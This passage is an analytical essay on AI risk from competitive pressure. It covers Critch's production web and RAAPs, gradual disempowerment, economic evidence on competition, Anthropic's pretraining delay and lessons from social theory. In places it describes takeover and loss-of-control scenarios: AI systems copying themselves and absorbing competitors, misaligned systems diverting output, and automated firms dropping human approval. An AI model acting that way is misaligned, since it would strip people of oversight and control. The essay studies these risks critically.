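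That conclusion is too broad. Their basic platform already filled half of each user's feed with popular posts from strangers, which is a simple recommendation algorithm. Without it, followers were much less concentrated, but users still followed their own side. So much of the inequality in followers seems to depend on the algorithm, while the political sorting does not.

All six reforms changed the structure, yet political sorting barely changed, which also counts against any general rule that changing the structure is easier than changing the agents. Engagement with verified news was easier to change. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) simulated 13,835 users and found that they engaged more with verified news when it was moved higher in their feeds. Adding more news also increased engagement, though by less, and a comparable study of real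 people found an effect in the same direction.

Agreement of this kind with human data is unusual. In their review of the field, Larooij and Törnberg found that many studies judged a simulation only by whether it looked believable. They also warned that language models exaggerate stereotypes and may repeat their training text. A model trained on thousands of articles about political division online might reproduce that division on any simulated platform. Three models trained on much the same text could all do the same, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Larooij and Törnberg recognize these risks in their own simulation and call its findings a starting point.

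The risk is smaller when the question is about AI itself, because Ashery and colleagues didn't use their agents as stand-ins for people, and in the production web, software would itself make the decisions. But the models in these experiments came out between 2023 and early 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them, so the results may not apply to the newer models.

### How to test a claim about a RAAP

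These studies suggest a way to test the claim that strong competition makes companies give up human approval of their deals, whoever runs them. A researcher could simulate 100 rounds of competition among 20 companies that sell the same product. At the start, all the companies require human approval, which slows them down and loses them some sales. Every few rounds, each company's director decides whether to keep the requirement.

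The product, the costs, the number of customers and the information each director receives should stay the same in every run. The researcher would change the directors and the sales a company loses by keeping approval. The directors should include models from several developers, with cautious and ambitious personas, as well as simple programs and some human participants. The table shows three possible results, as the percentage of companies that have dropped approval by the end.

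| | Weak competition, cautious directors | Weak competition, ambitious directors | Strong competition, cautious directors | Strong competition, ambitious directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim holds | 5 | 10 | 90 | 95 |
| The directors decide | 5 | 90 | 10 | 95 |
| Something other than competition decides | 90 | 95 | 90 | 95 |

Either of the last two results would refute the claim for these directors. The researcher has to decide beforehand which directors are realistic and how many companies must drop approval before it counts as a loss of control. Otherwise, if a cautious group kept approval, a defender of the claim could dismiss that group as unrealistic.

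Further runs could test the other parts of the RAAP idea.

- To see whether the process survives disturbance, restore approval at half of the companies in round 50 and check whether they drop it again.
- To look for a control loop, let slow companies keep all their customers. If approval disappears anyway, lost sales aren't what drives it out. Hiding the rivals' decisions would then show whether the directors had been copying one another.
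- To find out how many occupants matter, replace one director, then five, then all 20 at once. Ashery and colleagues' results suggest that a small group can sometimes change everything, and the human experiments with the drifting light suggest that gradual replacement can preserve what a sudden one would destroy.

Comparing a change of directors with a rule that requires approval would show which has the larger effect. It couldn't show which is easier to achieve, because a modeler can add a law to a simulation without having to get it passed.

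Each version needs many runs. Larooij and Törnberg ran theirs five times. If five runs all end the same way, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 20 runs the upper limit falls to 14 percent, and with 100 runs to 3 percent. The instructions should also describe the situation in neutral terms, because the model's training data may include Critch's post, which could lead the model to reproduce the outcome described there.

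The most important number in the simulation is the share of sales a company loses by keeping people involved, and only data from real industries can show whether it is closer to 10 percent or to 1 percent. If the researcher assumes 10 percent, most directors may well stop requiring human approval, but that result will be mostly due to the assumption.

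## How strong is competitive pressure, and can one actor resist it?

Competition does not quickly ruin inefficient companies. If it did, those still in business in any one industry would be about equally efficient, but they differ widely. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2010), the economist Chad Syverson reviewed studies of total factor productivity, which is a producer's output divided by a weighted combination of its labor, equipment and materials. In an average American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th percentile. In China and India the average ratio is more than 5.

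The gaps also last. A plant ahead of its industry tends to keep 60 to 80 percent of its lead a year later. If it kept 70 percent each year, it would still have about a third of its original lead after three years.

By comparison, a company that became 5 percent less productive because people had to approve its deals would be only slightly handicapped. But some of the plants at the bottom are about to close, so the productivity spread at one moment overstates how far behind a company can stay permanently. Syverson also reports that more productive plants are more likely to survive in virtually every country, period and industry that researchers have studied. Inefficient companies therefore do face competitive pressure, but it usually leaves them some time.

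Good management practices spread slowly even within a firm, where no rival prevents copying. In *What Drives Differences in Management?*, Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues (2017) surveyed 32,000 American plants and found that management practices account for about a fifth of the variation in productivity. Differences between plants of the same firm made up 40 percent of the variation in those practices. Firms have good reason to copy their own best plants, but many evidently hadn't managed to. Competition was one of four factors associated with better management, so it does push companies to improve.

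Companies need profit to stay open, and the more efficient company is also not always the more profitable one. Suppose two concrete plants use identical inputs. One makes 120 truckloads and sells them for $90 each, and the other makes 100 and sells them for $110 each. The first is 20 percent more efficient, but it takes in $10,800 while the second takes in $11,000. Most data record revenue rather than quantities, so the second plant would look more productive.

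Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. Efficient plants tended to charge less, so earlier studies, which used revenue, had mixed up the effects of efficiency and demand on survival and understated both. Because demand also affects survival, a company whose customers will pay extra to deal with a person can outlast a more efficient rival. In Critch's story this protection disappears, because the customers are increasingly automated companies that prefer automated suppliers.

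### Rivalry between states

A government can't go out of business like a company, but it may fear falling behind. Milner and Solstad measured how much this fear speeds up the adoption of technology. They followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in about 160 countries from 1820 to 2008.

In their model, companies that would lose from a new technology offer the government support for blocking it, while consumers, who would gain, offer support for allowing it. The government also wants to avoid losing a dispute with another country. When power is spread more evenly among countries, more disputes are worth fighting, so every government gains more from new technology. The companies opposed to the technology also have less reason to resist it, because they too would suffer from a national defeat.

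Milner and Solstad measured how concentrated power was from countries' shares of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, steel production and energy use. At the average concentration, use of a new technology grew by 4.26 percent a year. When power was one standard deviation less concentrated, use grew by 5.6 percent a year. Use would double in about 17 years at the slower rate and about 13 at the faster one.

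Sweden's railways are an example of how competitive pressure can work. Parliament had debated and rejected state money for railways for more than 25 years. Large landowners feared the political effects of industry, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in 1853, parliament approved large public investments in railways. Politicians had long known that railways could move troops, but the war made defense more urgent. By the early 1870s the state was spending almost 15 percent of its revenue on railways.

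The statistical evidence is weaker than its 80,000 observations suggest, because there is only one international system and its concentration changes slowly. Concentration is also measured partly by steel and energy use, which depend on technology, so adoption could be changing measured concentration. Milner and Solstad got similar results without those two measures, and found that changes in concentration tended to come before changes in adoption. This makes reverse causation less likely, but something else that changed over the same decades could still explain part of the result.

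If their estimate is right, reducing competition, as Critch proposes, would delay countries' adoption of the technology but not prevent it. Adoption would slow to about 2.9 percent a year if power were one standard deviation more concentrated than average.

### Can investors veto a government?

Fred Block argued that when investors dislike a government's plans, they stop investing and ministers back down. In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) used a formal model to examine how far this limits a government. They found that almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners is compatible with continued private investment if the government chooses the right taxes and transfers.

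The result depends on what the government taxes. Suppose an owner has $100 of profit and can either spend it now or invest it at 10 percent and spend the proceeds next year.

| Tax | If the owner spends now | If the owner invests and spends next year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $110 |
| 50 percent of all profit | $50 | $52.50 |
| 50 percent of profit the owner takes out to spend | $50 | $55 |
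| The same tax on spending, starting next year | $100 | $55 |

An ordinary profit tax cuts the reward for waiting from 10 percent to 5 percent. A tax on the profit that owners take out leaves the reward at 10 percent, because it takes the same share whenever they spend the money. The government can therefore transfer half of the owners' consumption to workers without discouraging investment.

The last row is the exception. If owners expect a future tax, they take their money out while they can, and investment falls. Elected governments usually announce and debate a tax before collecting it, so Block's mechanism may work mainly through anticipation. Owners must also be unable to avoid the tax by spending their profits abroad.

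For the production web, this means that competition in production need not determine how the output is distributed. A government could in principle tax what automated companies pay out, use the revenue to support everyone else, and leave the companies as competitive as before. But for the same reason, the tax would not slow automation or keep people in charge of the companies.

### Christiano's savers and Critch's reply

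In the comments under Critch's post, Paul Christiano wrote that competitive pressure implies that companies will produce and invest a great deal, but does not determine what society will do with the proceeds. Critch answered that companies that aim only to acquire more resources tend to defeat those that also have other goals, such as people having good relationships with their children.

Christiano thought that people who save more would outcompete the rest only very slowly. He imagined an economy where people save 99 percent of their income on average, but one person saves 95 percent and spends the rest. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he said, that person's share of it would have fallen by about half.

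The loss is smaller in the simplest model, in which everyone earns the same return and reinvests what they save, so wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate. If one person saves 95 percent while everyone else saves 99 percent, that person's wealth grows at 95/99 of the usual rate. When everyone else's wealth has multiplied by 10,000, this person's has multiplied by 10,000 to the power of 95/99, or about 6,900, which leaves 69 percent of the original share. The share would halve only if the person saved about 91.5 percent, or if the economy grew 28 million-fold. This correction strengthens Christiano's argument. The table extends the calculation to people who save less.

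| Share of income saved | Wealth multiplies by | Share of the economy kept |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 100% |
| 95% | 6,900 | 69% |
| 90% | 4,300 | 43% |
| 80% | 1,700 | 17% |
| 50% | 105 | 1% |

Even the person who saves half ends up 105 times richer, but has hardly any influence over what others do. The same arithmetic applies to a company that grows more slowly because people supervise it. If supervision cuts its growth rate by a hundredth, say from 10 percent a year to 9.9, the company keeps 91 percent of its share, but if the cut is a fifth, it keeps only 16 percent.

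"Slowly" here is also measured by economic growth rather than years. An economy growing by 3 percent a year takes about 312 years to become 10,000 times larger, but one growing by 30 percent a year takes about 35. If AI speeds up growth, people will have less time to notice that their share is shrinking.

Critch agreed that supporting humans would be only a small disadvantage in the long run, but thought that ignoring them could bring a bigger advantage early on. He described two societies that both want to preserve human values. In one, some companies come to care only about growth, but too gradually to alarm the leaders of either society. These companies make their society more productive. The other society fears falling behind, and the easiest way to catch up is to invest in such companies or copy them.

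The savings example leaves out copying, because nobody in it changes their savings rate. If people who save 95 percent start copying those who save 99 percent, the lower rate can disappear long before growth alone would have made it unimportant.

Critch added that companies that care only about growth would cooperate more easily with each other than people with complicated and conflicting values would. Christiano replied that an American widget maker that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold them, so competition would remove the generous firms. Christiano's argument is stronger, because companies that are competing for profit have to bargain with each other just as people do.

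He also asked why companies would gain by copying the growth-only ones, since people who care about human welfare can automate and invest too. The most plausible answer in Critch's replies is that software acts faster when directors stop checking on it. Neither gave figures for how much faster it would be or how much business the extra speed would win.

The rest of Critch's reply was about failed bargaining. Every board of directors might wish that all the others would slow down, yet none could arrange it. Critch thought there was at least a 10 percent chance this century that two or more cultures would give up control of their technology in this way until humans went extinct. Carl Shulman, another participant, thought that a few governments could prevent it. The United States and its allies accounted for more than $40 trillion of a world economy of about $130 trillion, and China for more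 than $14 trillion. These governments were few enough to negotiate and rich enough to accept a large cost while staying ahead of everyone else. Their AI advisers, if honest, would warn them of the danger. Shulman allowed that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 people who work at AI companies wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Like the Staffordshire pottery owners, they turned to a government, asking it to develop ways of slowing everyone together. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in September 2026. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed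 the same day, and that the head of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had dissented two days before.

Anthropic then slowed down slightly on its own. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

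The effect on AI progress may be much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

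Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. During the wait, researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland expects the wait to matter more if the company keeps it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. All of these estimates come from that one model, and nobody has yet been able to check them against events.

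The delay refutes the strongest version of the claim about competition, that a company in a close race can't slow down at all, but it doesn't show how long a company could keep delaying. Amodei himself, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping altogether "infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic was also freer to delay than most companies because it had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the announcement. A company that was short of money or a year behind might not have been able to do the same.

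Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining for six weeks. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post by StanislavKrym, asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably expose such a deception. A third wrote that safety problems had delayed OpenAI by about as long that autumn, in which case Anthropic would have lost little ground to it. Investors didn't seem worried. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of how much a longer delay would hurt the company.

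Amodei thinks restraint can even be an advantage. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, competition for staff works against competition for customers. He calls the result a "Race to the Top," but admits that it works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws other companies into the race to superintelligence as well as the race to be safe.

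One company's decision also can't show whether its leader or its position explains the delay. Amodei has worked on the risks of AI since 2016, and another chief executive might have started training in November. Or any company with Anthropic's money and its place near the front might have accepted such a short delay. It would help to compare Anthropic with a rival in a similar position, and to see whether Anthropic behaves the same way under another leader. If a competitor released a clearly better model while Anthropic was still waiting, that would be a harder test of its restraint, because Anthropic would then lose customers with each further week of delay.

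## What AI risk analysis gains and loses by borrowing from social theory

Marx, Weber and most later social theorists assumed that people would fill the roles they described. Even Luhmann, who placed people outside society, thought communication would stop without human minds. Institutions' dependence on people gave people some power over them. The mill hands of 1844 could stop the mills, and Kapp's coup failed partly because civil servants refused to work for him.

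People influence the economy, the state and culture deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because these systems need people to run. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines what could happen when AI removes that need. For example, a government that relies on taxes from wages has a selfish reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. If software does the work and companies pay the taxes, the government can neglect its schools without losing revenue.

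Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment, and it can happen without any AI system seizing power. Losses in one area can also cause losses in another. People who lose their income can pay for fewer newspapers and campaigns, so public opinion and the law may turn against them, which reduces their income further. Eventually the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

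Research on replaceable occupants provides only limited evidence about AI. The psychologists who put newcomers into small groups and the economists who studied leaders' deaths observed people replacing other people, never software replacing them. Even when the outcome barely changed, the process still depended on people who needed to eat and could leave.

Oil-rich states offer a partial test, because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue and need less from their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. So a government that needs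 its citizens less doesn't necessarily turn against them, at least where they already have strong rights. However, Norway still needs teachers, police officers and soldiers, whom AI might also replace.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical post, accepts that states may stop serving most people but doubts that everyone would lose power. People without wages could still own shares and land. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, a government could tax them at more than half. For example, if AI systems earned 70 percent of all income, a 50 percent tax paid out to people would raise the human share from 30 to 65 percent.

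But "people" here could mean very few people. If a thousand families own everything, the human share of income is still 100 percent. The post acknowledges this and describes such extreme concentration of power as a serious danger. It also raises concerns about misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its developers didn't want. Its guess is that a future in which all humans lose power even though developers have solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either of these. The main reason, which resembles Carl Shulman's reply to Critch, is that a few dozen people run the most important states and AI companies, and they could make a deal with the help of honest AI advisers.

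Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that people at the top often have little power over the institutions they head. Britain's tax office still collects customs duties in the king's name. Medieval kings had a large say in setting the duties and could spend the money, but the present king has almost no control over either. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution in the same way, whoever is nominally in charge. If they obeyed a president personally, the republic would have become a dictatorship.

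Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament fought Charles I and had him beheaded, and James II lost his throne. Later British kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to Charles and to Louis XVI of France. The comparison therefore supports a warning about violent takeover at least as well as one about gradual decline. The British king also still lives in a palace, which shows that a ruler can lose power without losing comfort or life, so Critch's story needs a further step to get from disempowerment to extinction.

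Kulveit's point about property is stronger. Shares and land are worth something only while a state enforces the owner's rights. Today a worker who distrusts the courts can still threaten to strike, but someone who lives on dividends has no such leverage and depends entirely on the state, whose judges and police may increasingly rely on software.

The two sides also disagree about culture. The post expects people with money to pay for ideas that serve their interests. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what people want, and that anonymous accounts run by people with hardly any money already influence some of the richest. But AI could also make persuasion easy for everyone. A commenter pointed out that the French court put up with Voltaire because no defender of the aristocracy was as witty. If AI can write equally well for either side, people who want to keep control might need only 1 percent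 of writers on their side to be heard.

According to the post, gradual disempowerment is most plausible if AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. Suppose an honest system would earn its owner $8 a day, while a more powerful one would produce $1,000, spend $990 on aims nobody shares and leave the owner $10. An owner who wants to keep up with the neighbors will choose the second system. If everyone does, people will be slightly richer than before, but 99 percent of what the economy produces will be worthless to them.

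This halfway state might not last, because millions of AI researchers could work on the misalignment and perhaps fix it. The post also suggests dealing with the problem once it appears, when people will understand it better and can use AI to help. Archer's argument for early action counts against waiting.

### A hundred companies with one model

Social theorists who treat people as interchangeable still assume that those people are separate. Suppose each of a hundred managers has a 5 percent chance of missing a certain kind of fraud. If their errors are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is practically zero. But if copies of one AI model do all hundred jobs and see the same evidence, the chance that they all miss it could be close to 5 percent.

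Statisticians have a formula for the cases in between. If n decision-makers have equally large errors, and any two of them have errors with a correlation of ρ, then their average judgment is as reliable as that of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 100 companies and a correlation of 0.2, the result is about 5. Adding companies hardly raises this number, because it can never exceed 1/ρ. An economy could have thousands of automated companies but no more variety of judgment than a small committee. Marres (2026) reports in *Social Physics, or the Interpretative Turn?* that the computer scientist Piedrahita and colleagues include this loss of variety, which they call epistemic monoculture, among the risks of adopting AI widely.

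Copies of an AI model can behave differently. Two of them can negotiate for rival companies, much as two graduates of the same law school can represent opposing clients. But they would still tend to have the same blind spots, and a fraudster who found one could use it against every company using a copy.

A developer can also replace every copy of a model at once. In the experiments with the drifting light, the group changed slowly because newcomers learned from the people who were still in the room. When a developer updates a model, no older copies remain to teach the new version. A process could therefore survive the failure of any single company but change course suddenly because one developer changed its model. Such a process would be robust but not very agent-agnostic, and a regulator would have to persuade only a few developers.

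### Training an occupant instead of persuading one

Weber's officials and Althusser's workers had spent years in schools that their employers didn't control, whereas a developer can retrain a model in a few months and install the result everywhere. This counts against Critch's suggestion that changing the structure may be easier than changing the agents. The suggestion fits British factory reform better, because reformers needed decades to get an effective law but had no way to retrain the mill owners.

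Developers must also want to make products that require supervision. Such products would lose them customers like the directors in Critch's story, so competition could keep developers from using this remedy even though it is technically easy.

Companies already have a commercial reason to make AI do what its owner wants, so Critch also thought an additional researcher would do more good by studying how automated companies could bargain with and restrain one another. Critch would reconsider if the biggest technology companies stopped trying to make their systems obey. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, answered that systems that served their users well could design this cooperation themselves. That would help only if the users asked for it before handing over too much control.

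Critch also warned against treating almost perfect alignment as perfect. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero. If each decision preserved 99.99 percent of what people care about, about 37 percent would be left after 10,000 decisions. This assumes that errors compound and nobody corrects them. If people restored the original aims after every 100 decisions, the loss would never exceed 1 percent. The calculation is therefore mainly a reason to keep the meetings that the directors in Critch's scenario cancel, because people could use them to correct errors.

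### When an occupant outgrows its role

Even an excellent clerk can fill only one position, and a general or charismatic leader who may overturn the system that produced them needs followers to do it. A very capable AI system could copy itself, fill thousands of positions and help design its successors. If it gained control of its competitors, competition would end. What happened next would depend on that system's aims, and a theory of competitive pressure would no longer explain much.

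One commenter on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* thought the biggest dangers come from agency. Kosoy and Paul Christiano held a similar view and had said that the AI systems in Critch's stories seem to be misaligned with their owners from the start. But in 2021 Critch personally estimated the chance of a takeover by a single system at no more than about 3 percent, compared with at least 10 percent for a race between cultures.

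Carl Shulman combined the two dangers, arguing that competitive pressure is the main reason anyone would give a poorly aligned system enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. Competition affects how carefully companies test a system and how soon they release it, while the system's aims determine what it does with its freedom. So even someone who thinks the danger lies in the system's agency has a reason to study the competitive structure around it.

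Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe made a similar case in 2019, when they added structural risk to the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. AI might help one nuclear power find another's hidden missiles. Both would then have a reason to strike early in a crisis, even if all their systems worked as intended and nobody misused them. Critch applied the term to the story of two countries whose warning systems start a war. A malfunction triggers that war, so it is also an accident. Better warning systems, more trust or a reliable way to de-escalate would each make it less likely. Critch thinks Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote too little about the control loops that keep such structures in place.

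### Who is responsible for what software does?

Some social scientists doubt that AI systems should count as occupants. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large AI models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, markets and bureaucracies. A language model sums up some of what many people have written, much as a price sums up some of what many buyers and sellers know. On this view, asking who gains from the technology is more useful than asking what it wants. The comparison is a better fit for a model that answers questions than for one that works through a long task and chooses its own steps.

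In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) object to treating agency as something inside an individual that grows as models improve. They argue that people attribute agency to one another when they decide who must answer for what, so who counts as an agent can change with the observer or the law. A company can shift the blame for harm onto an opaque neural network by convincing the public that its model acts by itself. Timaite and Castelle think their view supports licensing models that companies sell as agents. Their view is useful for assigning liability but is a poor guide to danger, because a program that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whoever the court holds responsible.

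Explaining AI risk through RAAPs can also make individuals seem less responsible. A director who says that competition forced the company to automate may be right or may be making an excuse. In *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, Gane and Burrows (2026) prefer to name people and, like Marxists who study AI, ask who owns it. Their main example is Peter Thiel, an early backer of OpenAI and a founder of the data company Palantir. In 2020 he wrote a preface for *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book that tells investors how the rich will escape democratic taxation. Palantir has since won a contract with Britain's National Health Service, initially valued at £330 million. Gane and Burrows argue that democratic oversight of such systems comes only after public services depend on them.

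Gane and Burrows also point out that Thiel prizes monopoly over competition. If the danger comes from owners like him, Critch's proposal to lower competitive pressure would not remove it. But they don't claim to show that the book's ideas caused any contract, and another company might have sold the health service something similar. That possibility matters to a minister who wants to prevent the next such contract, but it is a weak defense for whoever signed this one, because people are usually answerable for what they do even if somebody else would have done it.

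### What AI researchers can use

Critch complained in 2021 that hardly anyone studied both extinction risk from AI and agent-agnostic processes in technical terms. The AI researcher Richard Ngo goes further in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, suggesting that the principles of agency are the same at every scale, so evidence from economics, sociology and politics can significantly improve technical work on alignment. That is probably too hopeful, because people, unlike AI systems, can't copy themselves or be given new aims overnight. Borrowing is still worthwhile where a mechanism doesn't depend on these differences.

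Tight coupling is a good example. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some complex systems are so tightly coupled that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Critch thinks that building such systems can itself be a RAAP, because engineers often respond to the problems of tight coupling by adding more. The flash crash of 2010 spread through stock markets in the way Perrow described. American regulators responded by pausing trading in any major stock whose price moved too far within a few minutes. The pause works no matter whose algorithms are trading, so the remedy is agent-agnostic too. A compulsory delay before large contracts between automated companies take effect might work similarly, if companies couldn't avoid it by moving abroad.

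Other researchers found Perrow too pessimistic. Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Todd LaPorte studied what they called high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers, which do dangerous, tightly coupled work with few serious accidents. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing that looks unsafe. Critch agrees with the computer scientist Tom Dietterich that AI safety should learn from these organizations. But their safety depends heavily on experienced people who are present and free to interrupt, and a fully automated company would no longer have those people.

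Historical cases help correct the assumption that competition always lowers safety standards. Critch cites Will Hunt's 2020 study of AI in aviation, which stressed that companies can also race to the top or the middle. But a case can also mislead. Someone who thinks of airlines will expect standards to rise, while someone who thinks of early cotton mills will expect them to fall. Which comparison fits depends on whether the danger is as visible, and as costly to the company, as a plane crash.

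### Predictions that people can act on

Social scientists also know some mistakes that AI researchers are likely to repeat. One is explaining a process by its benefits, which Elster's demand for mechanisms guards against. Another, which sociologists discussed in a 2026 debate in the journal *Sociologica*, is looking for laws of society that work like laws of physics. Marres's introduction to the debate summarizes Petter Törnberg and Justus Uitermark's argument that no such unchanging laws exist, because knowledge about society changes how people act. "Competition leads to automation" is therefore a tendency that could weaken or strengthen once directors and governments believe it.

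Gane and Burrows discuss self-fulfilling prophecies, such as the fictional idea of cyberspace, which attracted investment that helped make it real. Fatalism about the production web could likewise help bring it about, but Critch did not intend to encourage fatalism and called the problems in the stories tractable. Warnings have also prevented what they predicted, as the chemists' warning about the ozone layer did. A warning is more likely to have this effect if it includes a way to stop the process, giving people an alternative to getting ahead of their rivals.

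People also need working institutions to act on a warning. Marres worries that AI could damage the means societies use to govern themselves and learn from mistakes. For instance, machine-written letters could swamp a public consultation until officials stopped reading any letters. Citizens might then understand the danger but have no effective way to respond.

Gradual disempowerment is also hard to refute. If people are still in control in ten years, its supporters can say that the process is slow, and if a few owners have taken over, they can call that a stage on the way. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticizes the argument as too abstract and asks, for example, what would push anyone to stop producing food, and how strong that pressure would be. Supporters could answer by committing to a prediction, such as that where taxes on wages shrink as a share of revenue, spending on schools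 and health will fall relative to that of similar countries. If it hadn't fallen after 15 years, their claim about the state would be much weaker.

Such tests require researchers to measure "influence" and "agency", which is not easy. Swarup (2025), in *Agency in the Age of AI*, starts from a standard model in which an agent has beliefs, desires and plans, and asks how an adversary could reduce its agency. The adversary could block the agent's actions, disrupt its planning, change its desires, persuade it that its goals are out of reach, feed it false information or leave it with only bad options. An agent can also end up with worse options without an adversary, as when someone trains as a programmer just before AI reduces the demand for programmers. Swarup concludes that a useful theory must cover many interacting agents and measure changes in their agency, which the standard model doesn't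 do. He knew of no simulations that modeled the harms of generative AI with agents in this way.

In Critch's automated companies, a researcher could count how many of a board's instructions the software carries out. But a board that has given up and approves everything would get a perfect score. The count should include only instructions that cost the company money, and the researcher should also check whether the board can still reverse a decision a month later. Carrie Friese, another contributor to the *Sociologica* debate, warns that automated methods lose much of the situation in which people act. Someone in the boardroom might notice, before any of these measures changed, that the directors had stopped asking questions.
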